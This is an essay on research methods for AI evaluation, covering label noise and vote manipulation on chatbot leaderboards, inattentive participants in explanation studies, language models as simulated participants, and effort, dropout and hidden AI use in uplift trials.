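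Collecting several labels per item and taking a majority vote reduces random errors. If each label has an 82% chance of matching the response that most attentive people prefer, a majority of three matches it 91% of the time. But voting also removes honest disagreement. If 40% of people prefer response 2, it gets 40% of individual labels, 35% of three-person majorities and almost none of the majorities in large groups. A developer who wants the model to reflect how divided people are should train it on the individual labels or on each response's share of the votes.

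### Chatbot rankings

The same kinds of noise affect public rankings. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena, a widely cited leaderboard, collects its votes. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two models chosen by the site, and votes for one of them, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. This prevents careless visitors from choosing the most famous name, but they can still vote without reading the answers.

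*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers took 55,000 of the site's votes, replaced some with random ones, and tracked the rankings of three arbitrarily chosen models. When they replaced 10% of the votes, two models moved by up to five places, according to a summary in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025).

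A five-place change in rank may represent a small change in score. If a model wins about half of its 1,500 comparisons and coin tosses replace 150 of those votes, its number of wins will typically change by about 9, which moves its Elo rating by about 4 points. It could pass several rivals if they are all within 4 points of it. With 150,000 comparisons and the same share of votes replaced, the typical change would be 0.4 points. This noise averages out as votes accumulate, but the uneven compression of Elo ratings does not.

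*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* also reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the order of top models. This means that some neighboring models are practically tied. It doesn't mean that a few random clicks would have the same effect, because the researchers looked for the votes that would make the most difference. A leaderboard that published confidence intervals and treated such models as equal would be much harder to change.

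Deliberate manipulation is more dangerous than carelessness because the false votes all favor the same model. The same paper cites earlier work in which a few hundred rigged votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top rankings. Hiding the models' names is only a partial defense, since other researchers found that an attacker can accurately identify which model wrote an answer.

Careless voters are difficult to find on such a site. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* suggests checking whether each user's votes imply a ranking of models similar to the one implied by other users' votes. This could work for people who vote often, but it would also flag attentive users with unusual tastes.

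## Explanation studies in which "no effect" may mean that participants did not read

Unlike most preference labels, the answers in an explanation study are right or wrong, because the researcher knows what the model did. Someone who clicks at random will therefore score low. But someone who reads the questions and skips the explanations can still score fairly well, and a useful explanation will then appear to have no effect.

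### How the experiment works

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set a pattern that later studies have followed. One of their models classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The forward test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs.
2. They predicted its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
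3. They studied the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

The effect of the explanations is the accuracy in step 4 minus the accuracy in step 2. The explanations never cover the inputs that people are tested on, because many kinds of explanation reveal the model's output. LIME, for example, approximates the model's behavior near one input with a simple formula, and its explanation includes a predicted output.

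In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the model's output for an altered input. The model had classified one review, "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", as positive. The altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny moment". Participants predicted the new classification first without help, then again with an explanation of the original classification. LIME's explanation listed "funny" and "moment" as words that had counted toward a positive classification, which correctly suggested that the altered version would stay positive. With explanations from LIME or one other method, five of six predictions were right, up from three of six.

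Hase and Bansal also chose the inputs for the forward test so that the model was wrong as often as it was right. Otherwise, participants could have done well by judging the reviews themselves and assuming that the model agreed.

### Why a useful explanation can seem to do nothing

Suppose people correctly predict a model's yes/no answers 62% of the time without explanations and 70% of the time after reading them. If 30% of participants skip the explanations but answer as carefully as before, they stay at 62%. The average with explanations is then 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 62% = 67.6%, so the measured gain is 5.6 points instead of 8.

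If 35 participants answer 16 questions in each round, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting the full 8-point gain at the usual 5% significance level. The skipping reduces this chance to about 48%. With skipping, the expected result is a gain of 5.6 points with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 11.3, which many readers would take to mean that the explanations don't work.

Participants who skipped the explanation are hard to detect. They would pass any attention check placed among the questions, and they score 62% rather than 50%, so they aren't random respondents. A mixture model designed to identify random respondents wouldn't detect them, and it also works badly this close to the chance level. The explanation is also the easiest part of the study to skip, because the software requires a prediction but can't make anyone read.

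Tiredness can distort the result more than skipping because the explanations come in the second round. If 30% of participants paid attention in the first round but answered at random in the second, the second-round average would be 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64%, a gain of only 2 points. If 40% did so, the gain would disappear, and with any larger share the explanations would seem to lower the average.

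Practice has the opposite effect, because participants have already seen the questions once. Hase and Bansal argue that only the explanations could have caused an improvement between rounds, but their participants also studied the same examples twice. Reversing the rounds wouldn't help, because participants would remember the explanations. A better solution is to have a second group do both rounds without explanations and subtract its change from the explanation group's.

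Scoring predictions only as right or wrong can also hide an effect. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), 86 people in a laboratory predicted which of 36 squares an AI would choose next in a board game. A random guess has a 2.8% chance of being right, and even someone who understands the AI fairly well will often miss. The paper proposes giving partial credit based on the AI's own scores for each move, so that predicting its second choice earns more than predicting its worst. This should make small improvements in understanding easier to detect, though it can't show whether they came from the explanations.

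### What studies with people have found

Hase and Bansal took more care than most researchers to ensure that participants were attentive. They tested 32 undergraduates in person, who had all taken a computer science or statistics course, and paid them $15 an hour, so rushing earned them nothing extra. A screening test checked whether participants understood the procedure and the type of explanation. Two failed it, and the researchers dropped a third for finishing extremely quickly.

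Before seeing explanations, participants were right about 63% of the time on film reviews and 71% on a task using a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The researchers tested five explanation methods and compared them by task and type of test. Only 2 of the 20 comparisons showed a significant gain. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points on the income task, and explanations that pointed to a similar known example raised it by 9.5 points in the counterfactual tests. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one significant result by chance.

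Few of these students are likely to have skipped the explanations, because they also had to rate how well each one showed the reasons for the model's output. The wide confidence intervals are a greater problem. A combination of four methods raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 7.4 points, with an interval from −2.0 to 16.7, so it may have had no effect or a large one. Some participants in the forward test also said that they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples, so they may have read and understood the explanations but then forgotten them.

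*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the counterfactual test to language models' explanations of their own answers. The annotators came from Mechanical Turk, but had to get at least 9 of 11 questions right in a qualifying exam and could ask the researchers for help while they worked. They read a model's answer to a yes/no question, with its explanation, and decided what answer to a related question followed from it, if any. When they made a prediction, it matched the model's actual answer about 80% of the time.

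There was no round without explanations, so this figure can't show how much the explanations helped. Chen and colleagues did include a control that gives some evidence of reading. They made the model justify the answer it had rejected, on questions that it normally got right. Annotators' predictions were right only 38.2% of the time with these forced explanations, compared with 83.4% with normal ones. Annotators who ignored the explanations should have done equally well with both, unless the answer displayed with the explanation changed too. But the control doesn't show how many annotators were reading. If readers were always right with normal explanations and always wrong with forced ones, the gap could be produced by only 45% of annotators reading.

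In January 2026, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* added the missing first round. Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth had 28 volunteers predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanations. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Treating the predictions as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3 to +7 points. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations improve people's predictions, but the result is also compatible with no effect, or with the example above, in which an 8-point gain shrinks because 30% of participants skip the explanations.

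Two other measurements suggest that many of the volunteers did read the explanations. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, although seeing a question for the second time could also make people more confident. They also justified each prediction in writing, and some justifications refer to details in the explanation. One participant wrote that the explanation had compared mail carriers to more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. This participant had clearly read the explanation, and the researchers present the case as one in which a persuasive detail led someone to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. Counting the justifications that draw on the explanations would give a much better idea of how many volunteers read the explanations than a few examples can.

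*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. It recruited 236 people from Mechanical Turk in early 2025. They completed 70 tasks about house prices for £1.50, which comes to less than £4 an hour. A control group saw an AI's price estimates without explanations. Each of three other groups also saw one type of explanation, which was either the features that had mattered most, a single example of changes that would have lowered the AI's estimate, or a range of such changes. When participants later had to predict the AI's estimates for new houses, the groups did not differ significantly.

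The completion times suggest that participants may hardly have read the explanations. The control group took 1,416 seconds on average, and the groups that saw 40 explanations took 1,485 to 1,516 seconds, which is only about two seconds more per explanation. Participants may have saved time elsewhere, but two seconds is very little for an explanation of a model with ten features. However, people who saw ranges were significantly better at estimating the houses' true prices while the explanations were on the screen, so some of them probably used the explanations.

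Röber and colleagues acknowledge that a long and difficult online study may attract superficial answers. They excluded people who failed their quality checks, but report only how many remained (236). A few months earlier, Kay's checks removed 47% of an open sample on the same platform. We can't tell from this study whether the explanations failed to teach people how the AI worked or people didn't read them.

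*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) reports a pilot with 33 people and four kinds of explanation for bird classifiers. Participants correctly predicted the classifier's decision 51.5% of the time with the researchers' own method and 33.3% to 46.5% of the time with the others. We might expect equal scores if nobody had looked at the explanations, but at least three of the methods belonged to different classifiers, which make different mistakes, so the scores may differ because one classifier was easier to predict. A group that saw each classifier's images without explanations would have shown whether this was the reason.

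*Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) studied what makes solutions to combinatorial problems interpretable. It excluded 41 of the 114 people who completed its exploratory study. Of these, 14 had failed both catch trials (questions with an obvious answer) and 30 had repeatedly pressed a button to report duplicated solutions, with 3 people in both groups. If the researchers had used only the catch trials, they would have kept 27 people they considered unreliable.

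### A design that can tell unhelpful from unread

Adding two control groups would resolve most of this uncertainty. One group would see a positive control, which is an explanation certain to help anyone who reads it, such as one with a sentence that states what the model will answer to the follow-up question. The other would see a negative control, which is an explanation that can't help, such as one written for a different question. The researcher would randomly assign participants to one of these groups, a group that sees the real explanations or a group that sees none.

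The next table continues the earlier example, in which people score 62% without explanations. It assumes that everyone who reads the positive control answers correctly and that the negative control has no effect.

| Situation | No explanation | Negative control | Real explanation | Positive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless explanation, 70% read | 62% | 62% | 62% | 88.6% |
| Useful explanation, 70% read | 62% | 62% | 67.6% | 88.6% |
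| Useful explanation, 10% read | 62% | 62% | 62.8% | 65.8% |

The positive control lets the researcher distinguish the first and last rows, which would otherwise be almost impossible to tell apart, and estimate how many participants read the explanation. A score of 88.6% on the positive control is 26.6 points above the baseline, out of a possible 38, so 70% of participants read the explanation. Dividing the observed gain of 5.6 points by 0.7 gives the true gain of 8 points.

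This correction assumes that people are as likely to read the real explanation as the positive control. A short sentence that gives away the answer is easy to notice, so the researcher should put it in the middle of a text as long as the real explanations. People who have seen one such sentence may start looking for others, so it is better to show the positive control and the real explanations to separate groups.

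The negative control is useful even when it changes people's answers. If it raises accuracy as much as the real explanation does, people probably benefited from thinking again rather than from what they read. If it lowers accuracy, as the forced explanations did in Chen and colleagues' study, people are reading the control and being misled by it.

Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, used a positive control to test their scoring. Annotators checked whether the points in a model's explanation reappeared when the model wrote about a new case. For news summaries, 81% to 89% of the points reappeared, but for medical suggestions only 51% to 59% did. When the researchers instructed the model to follow its explanation, the score was 100%. They concluded that the model, not the evaluation, caused the low medical scores.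 Annotators ticking at random would also almost never have produced a perfect score.

Researchers can measure reading more directly by asking a question that can be answered only from the explanation, such as which of four words it called most important. Loconte and colleagues used a recall question of this kind. The question is better asked after the prediction, because asking it beforehand would make people read more carefully than they otherwise would. Researchers should use the answers to estimate how many people read the explanation, since excluding those who fail could unbalance the groups.

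Reading times are easy to collect. At 240 words a minute, a 100-word explanation takes 25 seconds to read, so someone who leaves the page after 3 seconds can't have read it all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* found that online participants often spend only a few seconds on an explanation. A long time on the page is weaker evidence that someone did read the explanation, because participants can leave the page open while doing something else.

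Paying for accuracy gives people a reason to try. *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) paid its 993 Prolific participants a fixed fee plus a bonus based on accuracy. It also tested their understanding of the instructions before the study and, for 393 of them, again halfway through. Röber and colleagues offered a performance-based chance to win a £50 gift card, but only in the final part of their study, after participants had predicted the AI's estimates.

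But a bonus for correct predictions does little to reward reading. Suppose the bonus is 10 cents, and an explanation takes 20 seconds to read and raises accuracy by 8 percentage points. Reading it then earns the participant 0.8 cents on average, or $1.44 an hour. If the researcher pays the same 10 cents for a correct answer to a four-option question about the explanation, reading raises the chance of a correct answer from 25% to nearly 100%, which earns the participant about 7.5 cents on average, or about $13.50 an hour.

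### Replacing participants with language models

Studies can be large and cheap when language models make the predictions. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. It compared ways of describing the concepts that a text classifier relies on, and the same method did best with three different language models. But the researchers write that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank the methods similarly.

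These simulators don't always use the explanations, however. When Poché and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the real category names, such as "Surgeon", explanations made no detectable difference, apparently because the model could classify the texts without them. When the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly helped. Someone who saw only the first result might have wrongly concluded that the explanations were useless, as can also happen in a human study when participants don't read.

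The size of the benefit also depends on the simulator. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker language model by about 30 points and that of a stronger one by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. The stronger model had less to gain because it predicted better without help. The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because the human participants had to guess every time, while the language models could apparently decline to answer, which seems to have counted as wrong. Some of the models' improvement may therefore have come from answering more often. On the questions that people had also answered, a language model matched the human prediction only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

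Chen and colleagues had found closer agreement. On yes/no questions, Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement adjusted for chance, was 0.49 between GPT-4 and humans and 0.50 between humans. On a task about which of two responses a model would prefer, kappa was 0.30 between GPT-4 and humans and 0.27 between humans. The researchers used GPT-4 in place of people for the rest of that task.

Careless annotators could produce the second result even if GPT-4 were a poor substitute. Random labels lower agreement between two humans more than agreement between a human and a language model, because only one member of the second pair can be careless. If a fifth of the human labels were random, agreement would be higher among attentive people (kappa of about 0.41) than between attentive people and GPT-4 (about 0.37).

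A simulator may also improve without understanding the model any better. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had GPT-5-mini predict three models' answers to questions about short passages. Seeing the models' step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while seeing justifications written after the answer raised it by only 3 to 4. But one model's reasoning also helped to predict the others. Llama 3's reasoning added 24.0 points for predicting Llama 3 itself and an average of 18.2 points for predicting the other two. About three-quarters of this benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage, which would help to predict any competent model. An explanation from a different model would be a good extra control in human studies too.

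With DeepSeek-R1 as the simulator, the gain was 17.9 points instead of 24.0, but step-by-step reasoning was still the most helpful kind of explanation. Hong and Roth leave open how closely such results match human understanding.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful null result with simulators. The researchers looked for surprising behavior in language models and tested what caused it by editing the prompt. In 26 of 30 responses, one model misdescribed what a piece of code did. After the researchers renamed two parameters, it did so in only 1 of 30. Another language model then predicted whether such an edit would change the behavior. It was given the original conversation and, in some conditions, one of three interpretability tools, which describe a model's internal activity.

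None of the tools improved the predictions, whether the predictor was Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Karvonen and colleagues then checked whether the predictors had ignored the tools, and found that the tools' outputs did change their answers, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. For one tool, the researchers also looked for explicit statements that the edited feature caused the behavior, and found them for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behavior. This is good evidence that the predictors used the tools but that the tools did not help with this task.

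Researchers can make the same check with people by counting how many predictions change between rounds. Some will change even without an explanation, so researchers need a comparison group that repeats the questions without one. If both groups change 15% of their predictions, the explanations had little influence. If the explanation group changes 35%, the comparison group changes 15%, and the explanation group's accuracy stays the same, people were probably reading explanations that misled them as often as they helped.

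Language models that simulate participants are most useful for preparing a human study. Researchers can use these simulators to check, at little expense, whether an explanation contains information that helps predict the explained model's outputs, and whether the positive and negative controls work as intended. If explanations help several simulators but not people, the controls can show whether people didn't read the explanations or read them but couldn't use them. If explanations help no simulator, a human study may still be worthwhile because people may notice things the simulators miss, but a null result would be less surprising.

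## Uplift trials and the problem of effort, dropout and hidden AI use

Participants can be inattentive for weeks in an uplift trial, compared with a few seconds in an explanation study. They are more likely to give up than to click at random, because nobody completes a long laboratory task by luck. People in the control group may also secretly use the AI that the researchers are trying to withhold.

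### Which way each problem moves the result

Suppose that 40% of people would complete a task with AI and 20% without it if everyone tried and followed the rules. The next table shows what happens when a quarter of one or both groups don't try or don't follow the rules. The numbers are hypothetical.

| What a quarter of the group does | With AI | Without AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
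| Nothing unusual | 40% | 20% | 20 points | 2.0 |
| Gives up, in both groups | 30% | 15% | 15 points | 2.0 |
| Gives up, in the control group only | 40% | 15% | 25 points | 2.7 |
| Gives up, in the AI group only | 30% | 20% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| Secretly uses AI, in the control group | 40% | 25% | 15 points | 1.6 |
| Ignores the AI, in the AI group | 35% | 20% | 15 points | 1.8 |

As in the earlier laboratory example, when participants in both groups give up, the difference between the groups shrinks but the ratio does not change. Hidden AI use in the control group shrinks both the difference and the ratio, while discouragement in the control group inflates both.

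Control participants may become discouraged because they know that others have AI. Shadish, Cook and Campbell call this resentful demoralization in their standard textbook on experiments (2002). They also describe compensatory rivalry, in which control participants try harder to show that they can manage without the treatment. This makes the treatment look less useful than it is.

The table assumes that people who give up always fail, but on a written task, someone with AI can stop trying and paste in its answer. If that answer succeeds as often as an attentive AI user does, the same rate of giving up in both groups leaves the AI group's success rate at 40% and lowers the control group's to 15%, which inflates the difference from 20 points to 25. To predict the direction of the bias, researchers therefore need to know whether the AI could do the task alone.

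### Effort and attendance in the Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports an eight-week laboratory trial run by Active Site, a research nonprofit. The researchers assigned 77 novices to an AI group and 76 to a control group with only the internet, for 39 four-hour sessions. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). With only nine successes, the trial can't rule out that AI doubled the success rate or halved it. The models date from mid-2025, so the result can't show how much current ones help.

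Widespread giving up could have reduced the number of successes and so made the result less precise. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. Absence explains little of the shortfall, because all nine successes came from the 128 people who attended regularly, and only 7% of that group succeeded. The tasks seem to have been much harder than the researchers expected.

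Regular attenders were participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, with a session counted only if they were present for at least 90% of it. The other 25 people, 13 with AI and 12 without, left early or missed too many sessions. The published averages imply that these 25 attended roughly 27 sessions each, so most can't have left at the start. Only 4 of the 25 completed the cell culture task, compared with 91 of the 128 regular attenders. Missing about a third of the sessions seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Some people may have been less able to begin with, and others may have stopped coming because they were already failing.

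Attendance is also a weak measure of effort. The researchers paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, so someone who had stopped trying still had a reason to attend.

The researchers therefore also asked about effort, using the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. The average effort rating fell from 5.7 in both groups in the first week to 5.1 in the AI group and 5.4 in the control group by the eighth week. The difference between the groups was small, given that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2. Average frustration also fell in both groups. The control group became more convinced over time that AI would have helped, which could have discouraged them, but there is no sign of this in the ratings.

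However, the ratings may have missed the people who matter most, because participants rated only the tasks they reported working on that day and someone who did nothing gave no rating. Records of progress are more useful here. The researchers divided four of the tasks into steps, beginning with whether a person had started at all, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they monitored. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because nobody can reach the later steps of a task without passing the earlier ones. The AI group's early lead could reflect better information, greater motivation or both.

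Hidden AI use was probably rare. The researchers blocked language models on the trial's devices and network but couldn't control what people did at home. In a survey at the end of the trial, 65 of the 76 control participants said they had never used AI during the study. Two said they had used it once, two said occasionally (in up to a quarter of sessions), and seven didn't answer. Excluding the four who reported AI use changed none of the conclusions. People may be reluctant to admit breaking a rule, but even if all seven who didn't answer had used AI, the total would be only 11 of 76, or 14%.

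### Three ways to analyze the same trial

An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in their assigned group, whatever they then did. A per-protocol analysis includes only people who followed the study's rules. The cell culture task shows how the two can differ. The last row below is the full groups minus the regular attenders.

| Participants | With AI | Without AI | Difference | Ratio | P |
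|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 13.6 points | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 17.2 points | 1.28 | 0.025 |
| Everyone else | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 2 of 12 (16.7%) | −1.3 points | 0.92 | |

Nearly the same share of each group attended regularly, 83% with AI and 84% without, and the other participants rarely succeeded. Adding them to the analysis therefore multiplies both success rates by a little less than 0.9, which shrinks the difference between them but barely changes their ratio.

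The result for regular attenders calls for caution, even though it meets the usual 5% threshold. Both P values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI. A two-sided test would give about 0.05 for the attenders. The researchers also tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for multiple testing, and only cell culture showed a significant result.

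The larger concern is that people decided whether to keep attending after they knew which group they were in, so different kinds of people may have stayed in each group even though the attendance rates were similar. If AI could affect attendance in only one direction, Lee's method for bounding the effects of dropout would put the effect between about 16 and 18 points for people who would have attended whichever group they were in. The bounds are narrow because the attendance rates are similar.

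The bounds widen if AI kept some people in the trial and drove others out. Suppose AI kept five people in and drove five others out. Each group would still have 64 attenders, but only 59 of them would have attended either way. If the five whom AI kept in all succeeded, and the five in the control group who would have left with AI all failed, the effect on the remaining people would be 46/59 − 40/59, or about 10 points. If the first five all failed and the second five all succeeded, it would be about 27 points. Nobody knows whether AI affected attendance in this way, so the 17.2-point estimate is better treated as a supporting result.

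The intention-to-treat difference was 13.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.8 to 28.1). This difference estimates the effect of giving novices access to AI, including those who then stop coming. AI probably helped with this task, but we can't tell from the trial by how much.

Neither analysis deals with people who use AI when they shouldn't, or don't use it when they could. A complier estimate does. A complier is someone who uses AI if assigned to it and doesn't otherwise:

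effect on compliers = difference in outcome / difference in the share who used AI

The formula works because assignment changes AI use only for compliers. People who would use AI in either group, or in neither, add nothing to the difference in outcome. In the Active Site trial, 75 of the 77 people in the AI group (97.4%) used the models, while 5.3% of controls reported any use. The complier estimate for cell culture is therefore 13.6 / 0.921, or 14.7 points. It rises to 16.4 points if the seven controls who didn't answer the survey also used AI.

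This estimate assumes that assignment affects success only through AI use, and that nobody does the opposite of what they are told. A discouraged control group would violate the first assumption, because being denied AI would lower people's scores even if AI had no effect. The estimate would wrongly count the resulting gap between the groups as an effect of AI.

### Detecting hidden AI use in a writing task

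Hidden AI use is harder to prevent online. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to diagnose and solve in an email to an imaginary boss. Only some had a chatbot built into the page. Participants could earn up to 25,000 pesos (about $18) for good answers, more than 15 times the hourly minimum wage. This gave them a strong reason to try, but it also gave the control group a strong reason to use a chatbot secretly.

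The software saved a copy of each person's answer every minute and recorded whether they left the page. During the task, 31% of controls left the page. The researchers searched these people's answers for direct evidence of AI, such as emojis or fragments of a chatbot conversation, and found it for 6% of the control group. Another 7% of the control group left the page and then added text in a jump as large as those of people who used the built-in chatbot. So about 13% of controls probably used AI.

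This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Someone who pasted in their own draft from a word processor would look like an AI user, while someone who retyped an AI answer from a phone might be missed because they never left the page. The rate is much higher than the 1% of submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific, but one would expect more AI use in a long writing task with a large prize.

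In the AI group, 84% used the chatbot, so the gap in AI use between the groups was about 71 percentage points. Cruces and colleagues made intention-to-treat their main analysis. Access to AI raised scores by 1.242 standard deviations among people with less education and 0.834 among those with more. Dividing these effects by each education group's gap in AI use (70 and 71 points) gives complier estimates of about 1.8 and 1.2 standard deviations.

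The complier estimates depend on how well the researchers detected hidden AI use. Among people with less education, they suspected 11% of controls of it. The complier estimate for this group would fall to 1.5 if all of these were false alarms, and rise to 2.1 if the true share were twice as high. The intention-to-treat estimate stays at 1.242 in every case, which is a good reason to report it first.

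The analysis isn't strictly "intention-to-treat", because it leaves out people who didn't finish. Of the 1,795 eligible people the software randomly assigned, 621 (35%) dropped out. Completion rates were similar, at 64% with AI and 66% without, so dropout probably didn't create such large effects. But an analysis of everyone assigned would have needed outcomes, or bounds on them, for the people who left.

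The experiment also shows how AI can hide low effort. Of the chatbot's users, 64% submitted an answer that included a full copy of its text. The researchers divided the AI group by how much help people requested and by whether they spent more or less time on the task than the median. Among those who requested a lot of help, quick and slow workers scored about equally well on the task. But when everyone later answered questions about the task without AI, these slow workers scored about 0.67 standard deviations higher than the quick ones.

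The comparison doesn't prove that effort caused the better follow-up scores, because time is an imperfect measure of effort and people chose how long to work. It does show that a high score in an AI group is poor evidence that the person was trying. In the control group, low effort shows in the scores, so a researcher who looks only at scores will tend to find careless people in the control group and miss careless AI users. Excluding low scorers would then remove more people from the control group and make AI look less helpful.

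### Hourly pay without a reward for good answers

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found a much larger effect than the Active Site trial did. Its 57 novices worked on computer-based questions, and their adjusted accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. The paper describes the AI users as 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4.

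Most of the people who did the written tasks were staff who worked in person for $28 an hour, with no reward for performance. The researchers argue that these people had little or no incentive to cheat. This is reasonable, and hidden AI use in the control condition would in any case have made the effect look smaller. But the same pay gave people little financial reason to search the scientific literature rather than guess.

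Low effort could have inflated the effect, because the AI could answer many of the questions by itself. On most of the benchmarks with available data, the best language model working alone scored higher than novices who used AI. A bored participant could therefore do well by pasting in the AI's answer, but would probably fail without AI. A break-even calculation can show how much effort in the control group would need to have fallen to produce the whole gap.

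We can't tell from the scores whether the controls were trying. On the Virology Capabilities Test, participants had to select every correct statement from a list. Controls got 5.1% of questions right and AI users 27.7%. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement in a list of four would get about 6% right, and fewer with a longer list. The questions were so difficult that experts who used the internet scored only 22.2%, so a novice who worked hard could easily have scored no better than someone who guessed.

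Participants were also allowed to give up on a written question before the six-hour limit if they decided they had made no real progress since the last half-hourly checkpoint. At each checkpoint they submitted their best guess and their confidence in it. The AI users' scores rose over time on most benchmarks, while the controls' scores hardly changed. The controls may have stopped trying, or they may have kept searching without finding anything useful. A record of their searches would help show which.

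Some evidence suggests that low effort was not the main cause. The ten people who did the written tasks alternated between working with and without AI, so a generally lazy person would have lowered both averages. People could still have saved their effort for the tasks with AI, but the researchers' analysis of written comments found more frustration with AI than without it, which would be surprising if working without AI had demoralized them. On a long virology task, done by different participants who were given a key scientific paper, controls scored 58.2% and AI users 53.4%. Those controls were clearly trying, but they earned $50 an hour and came from the group with technical backgrounds, so they may have been more motivated than the people who did the written tasks.

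### Watching a few people closely

In a small study, researchers can observe behaviour that scores don't capture. *Measuring Skill-Based Uplift from AI in a Real Biological Laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) reports a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The researchers measured success and also observed how participants used the AI, the internet, the equipment and one another's help. An observer can tell whether someone has stopped working or is carefully following bad advice, though both would appear in the data as a failure.

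A study of ten people can't estimate uplift precisely. If it splits them evenly and four succeed with AI but only one without it, the one-sided P value is still 0.10. People may also work harder when someone is watching, so a closely observed study could underestimate how often participants give up in an ordinary one.

Observation may be most useful inside a larger trial. Researchers could choose some participants at random from each group and compare what an observer sees with the automatic records. This gives only a rough estimate of how many people give up. If observers watched 20 people and none gave up, the true share could still be as high as 14%.

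Observation can also help distinguish low effort from lack of skill. In lessons published by the AI evaluation group METR, one of the Active Site trial's organizers suggests that many participants may be slow to learn how to use AI well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although this might have helped them find out what had gone wrong in an experiment. Better training would help any who didn't think of it, and better incentives would help any who didn't bother.

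### Planning a trial around these problems

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for trials of this kind, drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. STREAM, a reporting standard for AI evaluations that McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, covers benchmark tests and explicitly excludes these trials. A team can still follow STREAM when it reports how the AI performs alone, which helps readers judge whether a careless participant could have relied on the AI.

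None of the 33 guidelines is about how to pay participants, so researchers have to work this out for themselves. Hourly pay keeps people coming, and a bonus for verified results gives them a reason to work. The bonus should reward partial progress when few people will finish. If 6% of participants complete everything, a $1,000 bonus for full success is worth $60 on average, and nothing to someone who is sure they will fail. Paying $100 for each of ten steps would keep more people trying. (These amounts are illustrations.)

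A bonus can discourage controls if they think they are competing with people who have AI. Cruces and colleagues avoided an unfair contest by ranking each person only against others in the same experimental and education group. Researchers who do this should tell participants in advance, because the rule can only reassure people who know about it. The guidelines also recommend offering controls access to AI after the study, which may make the wait easier to accept.

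Researchers should record effort in the same way in both groups during the trial. The guidelines suggest logging start and finish times, active and idle time, revisions, and the number of questions people ask the AI. In a laboratory, it would also help to record attempts at each task and requests for materials. A short weekly question about whether people are still trying to complete each task would cover those who have stopped working on it. If one group starts to give up sooner, the researchers can then find out why in time to act.

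The guidelines also recommend reporting results with and without adjusting for time spent. The adjusted result needs careful interpretation because AI can change how long people take. In Cruces and colleagues' experiment, AI saved participants about a minute or a minute and a half. When AI saves time, adjusting for time compares relatively quick controls with relatively slow AI users, and these groups may differ in ability. It is safer to report time as a separate outcome.

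Researchers need to define compliance before they see any results. The Active Site trial counted someone as engaged with the treatment after a single recorded use, while the guidelines give the example of using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. A strict threshold can describe how thoroughly people used the AI, but the complier formula works better when any use counts as compliance. Under a strict threshold, someone who used AI on half of the tasks would count as a non-user even though it may have helped them, so the formula would divide by too small a number and exaggerate the effect.

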